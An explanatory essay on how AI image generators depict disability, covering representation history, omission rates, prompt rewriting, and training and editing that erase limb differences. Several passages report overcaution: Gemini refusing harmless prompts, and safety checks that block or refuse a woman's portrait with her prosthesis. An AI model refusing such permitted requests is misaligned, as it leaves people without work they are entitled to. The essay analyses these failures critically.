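# How image generators should handle requests to depict disability

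## Disability in pictures and how an image generator works

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written request or changes a picture that a user uploads. People use these models for advertisements, school worksheets, profile pictures and jokes, and disabled people may appear in any of them. For example, a woman who lost her left leg below the knee might describe herself and ask for a portrait that shows her prosthesis as it is. Someone else might upload a photo of a classmate and ask the generator to make the classmate look disabled, as a joke for a group chat. Both requests ask for a person with an unusual body, and the woman's sounds more alarming because it mentions a missing leg. A badly designed system can refuse her request or draw her with two ordinary legs, yet still edit the classmate's photo as asked.

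### Who is disabled, and what a picture can show of it

According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023), about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, live with a significant disability, and the number is growing as people live longer. National figures can be higher. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026), a study of disability stereotypes in image generators, cites 28.7% for American adults, with cognitive impairments (13.8%) and mobility impairments (12.2%) the most common. It also cites a 2024 study in which only 2% of disabled respondents felt that the media represented them.

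An impairment is a bodily, sensory or mental condition, such as blindness, a spinal cord injury or depression. Impairments differ in how visible they are. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, worked with organisations of people with dwarfism and of people with impaired vision, and the two groups posed different problems. Dwarfism is visible in the body, but a viewer often recognises a blind person only by an assistive device, such as a white cane. Epilepsy, chronic pain and most cognitive impairments usually have no visible sign, so an accurate picture of someone with one of them usually looks no different from a picture of someone without it. Lichtenberg and colleagues limited their tests to impairments with observable characteristics, which excluded the cognitive impairments that head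 the American list. Anyone who counts disabled people in generated pictures by eye will also miss impairments that don't show.

People have long disagreed about what disability is, beyond the impairment. In the medical model, disability is a defect or illness in the person, and the remedy is treatment. The social model came out of the British disability movement, and its founding text is *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1975), from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS). UPIAS held that "it is society which disables physically impaired people", by isolating them and shutting them out of ordinary life. On this account, paralysis is an impairment, and the disability arises when the only way into a building is a flight of stairs. UPIAS concluded that disabled people are an oppressed group and that low income, then the focus of much campaigning, was only one part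 of their situation.

In *Defining the Disabled Underclass*, Ken Davis treated the World Health Organization's definitions as the typical example of the medical model and urged disabled people's organisations to keep to the UPIAS terms. The WHO's position is now somewhere between the medical model and that of UPIAS. Its fact sheet *Disability and health* describes disability as the result of an interaction between a health condition and a person's circumstances, including negative attitudes and inaccessible transport.

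The medical and social models of disability lead to different pictures. Someone who thinks in medical terms will put the impairment in the middle of the frame. Someone who thinks in social terms might show a wheelchair user stuck at the bottom of a staircase, or the same person at a desk she can reach, where nothing in the scene disables her.

They also lead to different wording. In her 2014 talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*, the Australian activist Stella Young said she used "disabled people" deliberately, because she thought society disables people more than their bodies and diagnoses do. The World Health Organization writes "persons with disabilities" and Thieme and colleagues write "people with disabilities", which both put the person before the condition. Both usages have committed defenders among disabled people, and users of an image generator will type either.

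### Older ways of picturing disability

Image generators learn from existing pictures, and pictures of disabled people have their own history. From about 1840 to 1940, hundreds of freak shows toured the United States. In his 1988 history *Freak Show*, the sociologist Robert Bogdan defines them as organised exhibitions, for amusement and profit, of people with real or alleged anomalies of body, mind or behaviour. His central claim is that no physical condition makes anyone a freak. According to circus lore, the manager of the Ringling Brothers sideshow spotted a very tall student, Jack Earle, in the audience in the 1920s and asked how he would like to be a giant. Earle was already tall, but the show's presentation would make him a giant. Bogdan writes that promoters misrepresented nearly everyone they exhibited and that some acts were outright fakes, such as the "armless wonder" who had tucked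 his arms under a tight shirt.

Bogdan also tells a story that makes the freak show harder to condemn outright. In 1984 Otis Jordan, a performer with underdeveloped limbs, lost his place in a sideshow at the New York State Fair after a citizen complained that the show exploited handicapped people. Jordan objected to the ban, but the fair still moved the sideshow away from the busiest part of the grounds and asked the showmen not to present people like him. According to British Portraits' *Reframing Disability*, the organisers of an exhibition of historical portraits also reached a mixed view after working with focus groups. They saw some exploitation, particularly of children with unusual bodies, but thought that most of the sitters had controlled their own lives and enjoyed some status.

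Photography let people look at disabled performers without buying a ticket. In *Staring at the Other* (2005), the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson describes a shift from staring at a person who is present to "virtual staring" at a picture. The viewer has no obligation to the person in the picture, who cannot respond, and only the viewer has the power to act. Meanwhile, medicine redefined the performers as patients, and the American public came to see disabled people mainly on telethons, which are televised charity appeals. Garland-Thomson describes disabled people through much of this history as "visually conspicuous while being politically and socially erased". A generated picture may not show a real person at all.

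In an earlier essay, from 2001, Garland-Thomson sorted photographs of disabled people into four "visual rhetorics", ways in which a picture positions its viewer. McRuer (2005), in *Crip Eye for the Normate Guy*, and Parra Gómez (2024), in *The Rhetoric of Disability on Instagram*, both set them out:

- The wondrous picture has the viewer look up in awe at a supposedly amazing feat. Garland-Thomson's example is a climber who scales a mountain in a wheelchair.
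- The sentimental picture has the viewer look down in pity at someone childlike or helpless, who seems to need rescue. Parra Gómez notes that people with dwarfism often get this treatment, in a "cute" version.
- The exotic picture keeps its subject far away and strange, and sometimes eroticises the difference. A nineteenth-century photograph of three young men with the skin condition vitiligo, sold as "The Spotted Boys", belongs here.
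- The realistic picture brings the subject close and plays the difference down. In the official portrait of Judy Heumann, who served in the Clinton administration's education department, the wheelchair is one detail among several.

Only the realistic kind presents the subject as the viewer's equal, though it is as constructed as the others, because someone chose the pose and the suit.

Young's talk concerns a modern relative of the wondrous picture. She gave the examples of a girl without hands who draws with a pencil in her mouth, and a child running on carbon-fibre legs, under captions such as "Your excuse is invalid". She called such images "inspiration porn", a phrase that had probably circulated on blogs for some years before she made it famous. She chose the word "porn" because the images objectify one group of people for the benefit of another. They are meant to make non-disabled viewers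 think that life could be worse. Young accepted inspiration as such, and said she constantly learned from other disabled people, for instance that barbecue tongs are good for picking things up off the floor. But she objected to praise for nothing in particular. When she was fifteen, someone wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award, and her parents pointed out that she had not achieved anything. Her anecdote suggests a workable test for a picture, which is whether the scene would still show an achievement without the disability.

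Disabled people now publish many pictures of themselves. Parra Gómez studied 100 images from 54 Instagram profiles of disabled people and grouped them under emancipation, sexuality, happiness, exceptional ability, rebellion and pride. In one, a young woman holds up the keys to her new flat. In another, a woman poses in lingerie. Parra Gómez picked the profiles partly for convenience, so the groups do not measure what disabled people in general post, but they show that some disabled people choose to appear as sexual or as exceptional, both of which look suspect under the older categories. How to judge such pictures depends largely on who made them and for whom.

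### Representational harm, erasure and exploitation

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is shown, apart from any material loss to an individual, such as a bank refusing a blind man a loan. A long run of pictures that show blind people only sitting alone in the dark harms blind people as a group, even if nobody can name a person who lost anything as a result. Lichtenberg and colleagues list three forms of representational harm: stereotyping a group, erasing it and demeaning it.

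Erasure means that disabled people or their impairments are missing from images. It can happen through default omission, when prompts that do not mention disability produce pictures without disabled people. It can also happen when a generator fails to render an impairment the user asked for, when an edit removes one from a photo, or when the system refuses the request. The woman who wants a portrait with her prosthesis could encounter any of the last three.

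Exploitation is the use of disabled people's image or identity for others' arousal, amusement or profit, in a way that wrongs them. A disabled model who sells her own photographs also profits from her image, but she wrongs nobody. In Otis Jordan's case, the dispute was about whether he was wronged, since the complainant thought he was being exploited and Jordan considered it his job. The altered classmate is a much clearer case, because the classmate has agreed to nothing and the joke depends on disability being laughable. Images of invented people can also be exploitative, as when a seller generates a fictitious amputee veteran to sell T-shirts by drawing on sympathy for real ones.

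### From the request to the picture

Developers train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable internal numbers, on a very large collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. In diffusion, a widely used method, they add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The trained network can then start with pure noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. Some newer generators instead build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, but they depend just as heavily on training pictures.

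Impairments begin to disappear at this stage. Thieme and colleagues note that data scraped from the web underrepresent disability. Incomplete captions further reduce the number of useful examples. A photo of a man with a hearing aid, captioned "man in a café", doesn't help the generator connect the words "hearing aid" with the object. Developers then filter the collection for quality, often with a model called CLIP, which converts each picture and each text into a vector, a list of numbers. CLIP is trained to make the vectors of matching pictures and texts point in similar directions. Lichtenberg and colleagues compute CLIPScore as the product **I**ᵀ**T** of the picture's vector **I** and the text's vector **T**, so the score is higher when the two match better.

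A developer who discards every image-caption pair below a certain CLIP score will lose good pictures of subjects that CLIP recognises poorly. If CLIP's training data included few prosthetic legs, a correctly captioned photo of one may score too low to be kept. Thieme and colleagues report that filters of this kind often remove data from marginalised groups. They add that automatic scores also cause problems when developers use them to judge a trained generator's output, because the scores often penalise accurate depictions of assistive devices and reward wrong ones, such as a braille display drawn as a sheet of paper. A developer who relies on these scores may therefore choose the worse model.

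An image service may use prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or alters the user's request before it reaches the image model, because image models tend to do better with long, detailed descriptions. "A woman with a below-knee prosthesis waiting for a bus" might become a paragraph about evening light and wet pavement. The rewriter can keep the prosthesis, add useful detail about it, drop it, or describe the woman as waiting "bravely." It can also block the request. Users who don't see the rewritten text cannot tell whether an error came from the rewriter or the image model.

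Generation itself pulls towards the ordinary. Many diffusion systems make two predictions at each step, one with the text and one without it, and exaggerate the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, text) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here ε is the predicted noise, x is the unfinished picture, ∅ is an empty text, and w is a number, usually above 1, that sets how strongly the text steers the result. The prediction without text reflects what pictures look like in general, and people in them usually have two legs. If training has tied "below-knee prosthesis" only loosely to any particular shape, the term in square brackets carries little information about that shape, and a larger w magnifies whatever the term contains, useful or not. The generator may then produce an ordinary leg or a more familiar sign of disability. Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the wheelchairs that dominate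 their results, which is that models put too much weight on the features that most sharply set a group apart. If the prompt does not mention disability, the text does not steer the picture towards it.

Editing starts from an uploaded photo. In one method, the user marks a region and the model fills in only that part. In another, the user gives an instruction such as "make the background a beach" and the model redraws the whole picture, using the original as a guide. The second method can change the person's face and body even when the user wants only a new background. Because the model tends to draw what is typical, it can add a finger the person doesn't have or remove their hearing aid. Editing also makes it easier to create a joke picture of a classmate, because the photo supplies the likeness.

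Image generators also use a set of checks, which engineers call a safety stack, to screen requests, uploaded images and finished images. Each check can stop a job, and companies differ in which they run and how strictly. A text check may flag "amputated" because the word also appears in requests for gore. A check on uploads may misclassify a residual limb as an injury, and a check on the finished picture may do the same even when the generator has drawn the limb correctly. The classmate's photo can pass every check, because "Put him in a wheelchair" contains no violent or sexual word and the resulting picture might look no different from one in a leaflet about accessible schools. To detect the joke, a check would need some evidence of who the boy is, whether he agreed and what the picture is for. Sometimes the only evidence is a phrase such as "so we can laugh at him" elsewhere in the conversation.

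## How often disabled people should appear when nobody asks

Most requests for pictures of people don't mention disability. A user types "a teacher" or "a crowd at a bus stop", and the generator fills in everything the user left open, including whether anyone has a visible impairment. Default omission occurs in these requests, but it only becomes apparent over many pictures, because a single picture of a teacher without a visible impairment isn't odd.

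### What researchers have counted

Very few people have measured how often image generators leave out disabled people when the prompt doesn't mention disability, and the existing studies are small. Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, gave 18 short prompts, such as "a color photograph of a worker", to the open generator Stable Diffusion XL and examined ten randomly chosen pictures for each. None of the 180 pictures showed a disability. But the researchers were interpreting the images as visual culture and did not design the set as a statistical sample.

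WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) is based on 250 videos that reporters made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, ten for each of 25 prompts. Nobody in the videos from open-ended prompts was visibly disabled. The reporters could have missed some impairments, since the clips for "A person walking" and "A person running" often showed a blurred figure or a silhouette. Many clips of runners showed only their legs, so a hearing aid would have been out of frame.

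Lichtenberg and colleagues had enough pictures for a much better estimate. They generated 119,680 with 17 models and used "Photo of a Person" as their baseline without impairment, but they don't report how many baseline pictures showed disabled people. Their results do suggest indirectly that wheelchairs rarely appeared unless the prompt called for them. When they sorted all the pictures into ten clusters by visual similarity, wheelchairs dominated two. Prompts for someone "disabled", "impaired" or "mobility impaired" had produced 98% of the pictures in one and 90% in the other.

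Audits of how generators depict particular professions tend to leave out disability. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (2024) compared the race and gender of physicians in 1,000 generated pictures with those of actual American physicians. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions of anesthesia, pain, and intensive care professionals* (2026) recorded sex, age, skin tone, ethnicity and rank in 4,400 pictures. Because neither audit recorded disability, neither would detect a complete absence of disabled doctors.

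In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues tested eight traits, including disability, on 26 occupations. A vision-language model sorted the people in the pictures as blind, wearing a hearing aid, using a wheelchair or "fit". The study's scores measure how far a set of pictures is from a chosen target, not how many disabled people it shows.

### What a picture of ten people can prove

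Suppose that 5% of people have a disability that shows in a photo. This is an assumption. The World Health Organization's figure of 16% includes many impairments that nobody can see, and the visible part depends on framing, since a head-and-shoulders portrait hides a prosthetic leg. If a generator draws *n* people independently and each has a probability *p* of being visibly disabled, the chance that none of them is visibly disabled is

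(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of people are visibly disabled, a representative generator would leave them out of about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of its pictures of ten people. One such picture therefore doesn't prove that a generator underrepresents disabled people, though a thousand generated people with no visible disability would be decisive evidence. The table repeats the calculation for a visible share of 1%, and for 180 people, the number in Jääskeläinen and colleagues' set if each picture counts as one person.

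| | If 5% are visibly disabled | If 1% are visibly disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of none among 10 people | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of none among 180 people | about 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| Chance of none among 1,000 people | about 1 in 2 × 10²² | about 1 in 23,000 |
| Resulting share if every picture of ten has exactly one | 10%, double the true share | 10%, ten times the true share |

The 180 pictures are strong evidence against a rate of 5% but weak evidence against a rate of 1%, because a generator with a 1% rate would show no disabled people in about one in six sets of that size. If there were no disabled people among 1,000 people generated, we could be 95% confident that the generator's rate was below about 0.3%.

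As the last row shows, trying to fix the problem by requiring a disabled person in every group picture would produce twice the true share under the first assumption and ten times the true share under the second.

The formula also assumes that each person is sampled independently, which isn't true of people in the same picture. A picture of a wheelchair basketball team contains ten disabled people, while a picture of a marching band probably contains none. A thousand pictures of one person each, generated from many prompts, would be a better test than a hundred pictures of crowds.

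Automatic counting can also overstate how often rare traits appear. If 5% of the people in a set of images are disabled, and the checking model identifies all of them but also mislabels 5% of the others as disabled, the measured rate will be nearly 10%. With the same error rate, the model could produce a figure of 5% for a generator that never draws a disabled person.

### Which rate to aim for

If a generator is meant to match the population, somebody has to choose which population, because disability rates differ between the world, the United States and the user's own town. Only visible disabilities should count towards the rate. Disability also becomes more common as people get older, but in the audit of anaesthesia and intensive-care pictures, fewer than 3% of the people shown were over 60. A generator that draws mostly young adults would have to draw more older people before the rate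 for the whole population made sense.

A developer could instead match the setting, so that a hospital waiting room has more disabled people than a fire crew. Researchers often judge how generators depict gender this way. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (2026) compared generated critical-care physicians with the real workforce, in which 27.3% of senior physicians treating adults are women. The figure was 9.3% in Midjourney's pictures and 78.3% in DALL·E 3's, so generators can miss this target in either direction. Few settings have usable figures for disability. More seriously, a setting's current share of disabled people may result from exclusion. If a law firm has no wheelchair users because its entrance has steps, a generator that matches the firm will leave wheelchair users out of its pictures of lawyers, as though the job itself ruled them out.

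If nobody chooses how often disabled people should appear, a model's output follows its training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that generative models are trained to match the distribution of their training data, including its biases, and that filtering the data can amplify those biases. Matching the data takes no extra work, but it is hard to defend on any other ground, because captioned photos on the web underrepresent disabled people for reasons unrelated to what teachers, for example, look like.

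Some people would show disabled people more often than their share of the population, to correct for past absence. Thieme and colleagues write that media representations of disabled people have historically been absent, stereotyped or inaccurate, and Jääskeläinen and colleagues call for "reparative" approaches that try to mend injustices done to social groups. If half the pictures people see are old ones with a disabled share of 1%, the new half needs a share of 9% for the total to reach 5%. But this leaves open how far back to correct and when the correction is complete, and a higher rate gives viewers a false idea of how common visible disability is. If the generator draws disabled people badly, a higher rate would also produce more bad pictures.

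The remaining option is to follow the prompt and add nothing, which leaves the content of the picture to the user. This is clearly right when the prompt describes the person. But when the prompt is only "a teacher", the generator still has to give the teacher a body, and it bases that body on patterns in its training data. Adding nothing therefore amounts to using the training data as the target for how often disabled people appear.

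The same fix can count as an improvement or a deterioration depending on the target. Shukla and colleagues normally aimed for a uniform distribution, which gives every option an equal share. This would be absurd for disability, because an even split over their four options would make three in four people disabled. They also tried a target taken from 48 real photos of computer programmers, who mostly dress informally. With the generator Kandinsky, switching to this target changed the score for varying the programmers' clothes from +0.88, a large improvement, to −0.79, a large deterioration.

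When a prompt doesn't specify people's bodies, the best starting point seems to be to show visibly disabled people about as often as they occur in the population, measured across many pictures and never within each one. This requires the fewest judgements about what anyone deserves. Generators should depart from that rate when the facts of the setting are fixed, as with a particular historical regiment, but not when they are only customary, as with the law firm.

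### Adding people by rewriting the prompt

The best-known remedy is prompt rewriting. When a prompt asks for people, the rewriter adds descriptions of traits the prompt leaves open. "A teacher helping a pupil" might become "a teacher in her fifties with a hearing aid helping a pupil". This is cheap because the developer does not have to retrain anything.

OpenAI announced such a measure for its generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, and was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. Users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but this figure measures users' impressions, not how often any group appeared. OpenAI did not explain the mechanism in the post, but a spokesperson told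 New Scientist that the company was modifying prompts.

The traits OpenAI named did not include disability. Some weeks later, the blog post *Disability and DALL·E* reported that more than 800 prompts had produced no visibly disabled person unless the prompt asked for one. Some of the prompts were not about people, and some may have predated the change, so this evidence is anecdotal, though the number of prompts is fairly large.

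OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the model's risks, gives the fullest public account of the method. The people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned the instructions ChatGPT follows when it rewrites requests, so that it would describe people more diversely when the user had been vague. The company scored several set-ups on how well they produced the behaviour it wanted. The original instructions scored 60.8, the tuned ones scored 64.0, and the tuned ones followed by a second rewriting step scored up to 77.1. OpenAI released the tuned instructions without the second step, partly because that step would have made users wait longer.

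In the card, OpenAI acknowledges problems with rewriting prompts. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park also changed the park behind him. Rewriting sometimes put people into scenes that had none. In one case, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman to a prompt about a palace of tiny potato kings. OpenAI also acknowledges that its default mix of people may not match any particular culture or region.

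OpenAI's bias tests measured whether the rewriter added race and gender correctly, and in what proportions, so a rewriter could pass them all without ever adding a disabled person. OpenAI mentions disability only when it notes that the model had associated blindness and deafness with unrepresentative objects, such as coverings over the eyes and ears, and all the examples come from prompts that name the impairment.

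### Google's pause and what companies do now

Google launched image generation in its Gemini app in February 2024 and stopped it from making images of people about three weeks later, after users showed that it drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* records a similar complaint about Meta's generator and the American Founding Fathers. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024).

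In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for requests such as "someone walking a dog", but had failed to exempt requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan still defended the original aim and wrote that users probably don't want people of only one ethnicity "(or any other characteristic)". That phrase might include disability, but he did not mention it.

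The episode gives good reason to exempt historical requests, but little reason to oppose variety in general. A request for "someone walking a dog" involves no particular historical facts, so showing a blind dog walker wouldn't be inaccurate. Showing a wartime fighter pilot with a white cane would be the same kind of error as Gemini's soldiers.

Companies have since said little about their methods. In March 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was researching changes to training data and users' prompts to make Sora less biased, but OpenAI declined to give details. Its researchers had warned in Sora's system card that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". None of these statements, from 2022 to 2025, names disability as a trait that a prompt rewriter adds, and it remains unclear whether the generators of late 2026 add it.

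A rewriter that did so could avoid a quota by choosing at random. For each person whose body the prompt leaves open, code would draw a random number and, in 5% of cases, tell the language model to add an impairment. Most pictures of ten people would still show no disability, but across many pictures about 5% of these people would have an impairment. The code would have to name a particular impairment, because the word "disabled" alone tends to produce a wheelchair. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) traces this pattern through earlier studies. The code would also need to check for side effects on other traits. When Shukla and colleagues used an existing method to correct one trait at a time, they made the balance of other traits worse in over 29% of cases.

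In *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack et al., 2024), disabled participants suggested showing several varied images for each prompt, together with the prompt that produced them. Chance would rarely provide this variety. If 5% of generated teachers are disabled, about 81% of sets of four will include no disabled teacher. A developer who puts one in every set raises the share to 25%, far above the share in the population. This overrepresentation does less harm in a set than in a single picture, because the user can see the alternatives and choose which one to keep.

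## Requested impairments that are left out or edited away

In *When AI Erased My Disability*, an essay for TIME, Jessica Smith describes asking ChatGPT for pictures of herself. Smith, who swam for Australia at the Paralympics, was born without her left arm and writes that her disability "is not something to hide or fix." ChatGPT could give her a polished professional look or put her on a sunny holiday, but it drew her with two arms. It still didn't draw her as she is when her prompts explicitly mentioned her disability.

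BBC News reported a similar attempt from the summer of 2025. According to *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases* (Rufo, 2025), Smith uploaded a full-length photo and specified that her left arm was missing from below the elbow. Every picture showed her with two arms or a prosthesis, according to Digital Watch's *A Paralympian's fight to be seen by AI*. Months later, after press coverage and reported updates to the model, ChatGPT produced a correct picture.

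In Smith's attempts, the generator sometimes doesn't draw an impairment that the user asks for, and sometimes removes one that is visible in the uploaded photo when editing it.

The difference matters for working out the cause, because a text-to-image generator has to produce the shape of Smith's arm from its training, whereas an editing model is given an image of the arm. Removal is also easier to miss than omission. People who ask for an impairment will look for it in the result, but someone who brightens a family photo may not notice that a grandfather's hearing aid has gone.

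### Too few photos, and fewer with useful captions

ChatGPT's reply to Smith attributed the failure to a lack of data. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without access to its image model's training records. But photos of people with limb differences are scarce.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, found that pictures of prosthetic limbs were scarce when they built ProPose, a collection of pictures for training software to recognise the positions of people's limbs. They started with LDPose, an earlier collection of 28,000 images that focuses on limb differences. Even there, only 0.19% of the labelled elbows and 1% of the labelled wrists were prosthetic. Searching social media and search engines added only 1,807 usable photos, partly because LDPose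 already contained many of the available ones. By comparison, COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos, has about 200,000 images.

These figures describe what one team could find, and a commercial generator learns from a far larger collection. But incomplete captions and CLIP filtering both shrink the useful part of that collection, and the two losses multiply. Suppose one in five photos of people with a limb difference has a caption that mentions it, and the filter discards half of those. Only a tenth of the photos would then help the generator link the words to the body shape.

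Some amputees now offer their own photos as training data, as in Ottobock's *Dear AI*, a campaign by a maker of prostheses.

Scarcity affects some impairments more than others. *Toward Inclusive Avatar Design with Limb Differences Through Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, Gois and Takahashi, 2026) reviews the 3D figures that represent users in games and virtual reality. Designers can add a wheelchair, a hearing device or a prosthetic leg to a standard figure as a separate item, but to show a missing limb without a prosthesis, they have to change the body and the skeleton that moves it. Yamada and colleagues conclude that people with limb differences who don't use prostheses often remain the most "invisible" in virtual spaces.

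Smith's results show a similar pattern, although image generators don't assemble people from parts in this way. Her images showed either two ordinary arms or a prosthetic one, and both keep the outline of a complete body.

### Skeletons with a full set of joints

Pose-estimation software finds a person's joints in a picture and connects them into a stick figure. The usual format, from COCO, has 17 points, including two elbows and two wrists. The format can't record that a wrist doesn't exist. When Qi and colleagues ran standard models on people with limb differences, the models put biological joints on prostheses or marked limbs that weren't there.

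This can affect generated pictures because developers use stick figures to control them. For example, in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) extracted a stick-figure skeleton from each source photo and passed it to the generator FLUX through ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generated person follow the skeleton's pose. If the software marked a left wrist on a photo of Smith, the generator would receive an instruction to draw one.

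That last step is an inference, and it may not apply to Smith's case. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT's image editor uses skeletons, and an editor that works directly from the photo could remove a limb difference without them.

### Training that counts a missing limb as a defect

Image generators are known for drawing hands with six fingers, and developers have good reason to fix such errors. In *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave four popular generators 500 prompts about people and found distorted bodies in nearly half the pictures. But counting distortions automatically requires defining them, and the definitions in this research also describe some real people.

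Ma and colleagues define distortions as abnormalities that "deviate from normal physiological standards". One of their four types is absence, "the abnormal lack or reduction in the number of body parts", such as absent arms. Their examples of distortions also include medical conditions that people are born with, such as oligodactyly (having fewer than five fingers on a hand), anotia (having no external ear) and syndactyly (having fused fingers). Another type, deformation, includes "uneven eyes", which many people have.

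The annotators who labelled the 4,700 pictures were also told that, in doubtful cases, they could try the pose themselves and should not mark it as a deformity if they could do it naturally. This test is sensible for judging whether a wrist can bend that far, but it takes the annotator's own body as the standard, and someone with five fingers on each hand can't reproduce a hand that has three.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Generated Person Existed in Real-world?*, built HumanCalibrator, a tool that detects and repairs abnormalities that make a person "impossible to exist in the real world". These include absent ears, hands, arms, legs and feet. For the detector, they trained a vision-language model on ordinary photos in which they had covered one body part with background. The model had to name the missing part and its location, so it learned to infer from the rest of the body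 where a hand, for example, should be. When the detector finds an absent part, a second model paints it in, and the process repeats until the detector finds nothing missing.

On 1,000 labelled frames from generated videos, the tool detected about 81% of missing body parts, averaged over six kinds of part, compared with 26% for the best existing model tested. The prompt for GPT-4o, another model in the comparison, presented it as obvious that everyone has one head and two each of ears, arms, hands, legs and feet. Wang and colleagues' own detector worked without such a statement because it had learned from every training example that a body without a visible hand has lost one. If a generator drew Smith correctly, the detector would probably report a missing hand, and the tool would then add one.

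Li and colleagues used similar judgements to train a generator. They began with generated pictures of people whose anatomy looked right, and made a worse copy of each by introducing an error, such as a missing or extra finger, into one part of the body. Annotators kept 10,652 of about 25,000 pairs. The team then used preference training, which adjusts a generator so that it favours the better picture in each pair. The method relies on a preference gap:

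δ = [L₀(good) − L(good)] − [L₀(bad) − L(bad)]

L is the generator's prediction error on a picture, and L₀ is the error of a copy from before training. The gap is positive if training has improved the generator more on good pictures than on bad ones. Ordinary preference training keeps increasing the gap, which in this case made the pictures worse overall. Li and colleagues instead aimed for a small fixed gap and weighted the altered part of the body eleven times as heavily as the rest of the picture.

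Human raters found anatomical errors in 45.2% of FLUX's pictures before the training and 26.8% after it. An automatic judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, found them in 41.7% before and 28.9% after. The judge's instructions were to fail a picture if "required limbs are absent", or if fingers were missing "without a plausible cause". The listed exceptions all concern fingers hidden from view, for instance in a fist or behind an object, and none covers people who have fewer fingers.

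Smith suspects that these systems fail her because "we assume everyone wants to 'improve' their image" and treat disability as a lesser option. The three papers show how such an assumption could enter a generator without anyone intending it. But none of them tests whether a generator can still draw a limb difference on request after such training, so the link to failures like Smith's is an inference. It is also unclear which companies, if any, use these methods.

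Preference training might not do much damage, because the two pictures in a pair share a caption. If the caption doesn't mention a missing finger, the generator ideally learns to draw a complete hand unless the prompt says otherwise. It would then still follow a request for a hand with three fingers. But it could instead learn that missing fingers are always wrong. Li and colleagues note that their trained models sometimes drew a well-formed hand but got the requested gesture wrong, for example when the prompt involved counting to five. They attribute this to the original generator, but the examples don't establish the cause.

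Researchers could test this directly with little effort by asking the generator for people with specified limb differences before and after the training, and counting how often it drew them correctly. If the training did cause harm, they could add pairs that teach the opposite. In one such pair, the caption would describe a woman whose left arm ends below the elbow, the good picture would show her that way, and the bad picture would give her two complete arms.

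Filtering training data carries a clearer risk. Ma and colleagues suggest using their detector for this, but it checks only the image, not the caption, so it could discard a correctly captioned photo of a woman with one arm as readily as a picture that left out an arm by mistake. They trained it on generated images, so its behaviour on real photos is uncertain, but a developer could test this before using it.

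### Six editors compared

The best measurements of how editing removes impairments come from Qi and colleagues, who tested six image editors because they needed one to make more training pictures for ProPose. Each editor had to change a person's pose without altering their prosthesis or residual limb (the part of a limb that is present when the rest is missing). The team reviewed 100 results per editor.

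| Editor | Pose clearly changed | Prosthesis or residual limb preserved | Severe visual errors | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 100% | 96% | 4% | 80% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 100% | 88% | 12% | 72% |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 36% | 100% | 8% | 36% |
| Seedream | 36% | 56% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 28% | 28% | 52% | 12% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 20% | 20% | 72% | 8% |

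GPT Image 2's perfect score for preservation is less impressive than it looks, because it left the pose more or less unchanged in 64% of its results. An editor that returned every photo untouched would also score 100%. Still, GPT Image 2 kept the prosthesis or residual limb in all the pictures where it changed the pose.

The weakest editors often damaged the limb without changing the pose as the prompt asked. Qwen-Image-Edit failed to change the pose in 72% of its pictures and failed to preserve the limb in 72%, so at least 44% had both failures. For FireRed-Image-Edit, the same calculation gives at least 60%.

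All six editors started from photos that showed the limb, so a lack of training photos can't fully explain the low scores. The lack of training photos may have made the task harder, but Google's editors mostly succeeded.

Small differences in the table mean little, because reviewers probably scored only 25 pictures for each editor. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which would be extremely unlikely if they had scored 100 pictures separately for each one. With 25 pictures, Nano Banana 2's lead over Nano Banana Pro in preservation is only two pictures, although the gap between Google's editors and the bottom two is still far too large to be chance. The three listed criteria also don't fully explain the acceptance rates. At most 8% of Nano Banana 2's pictures can have failed any of them, yet reviewers rejected 20%, so they must have had other reasons too.

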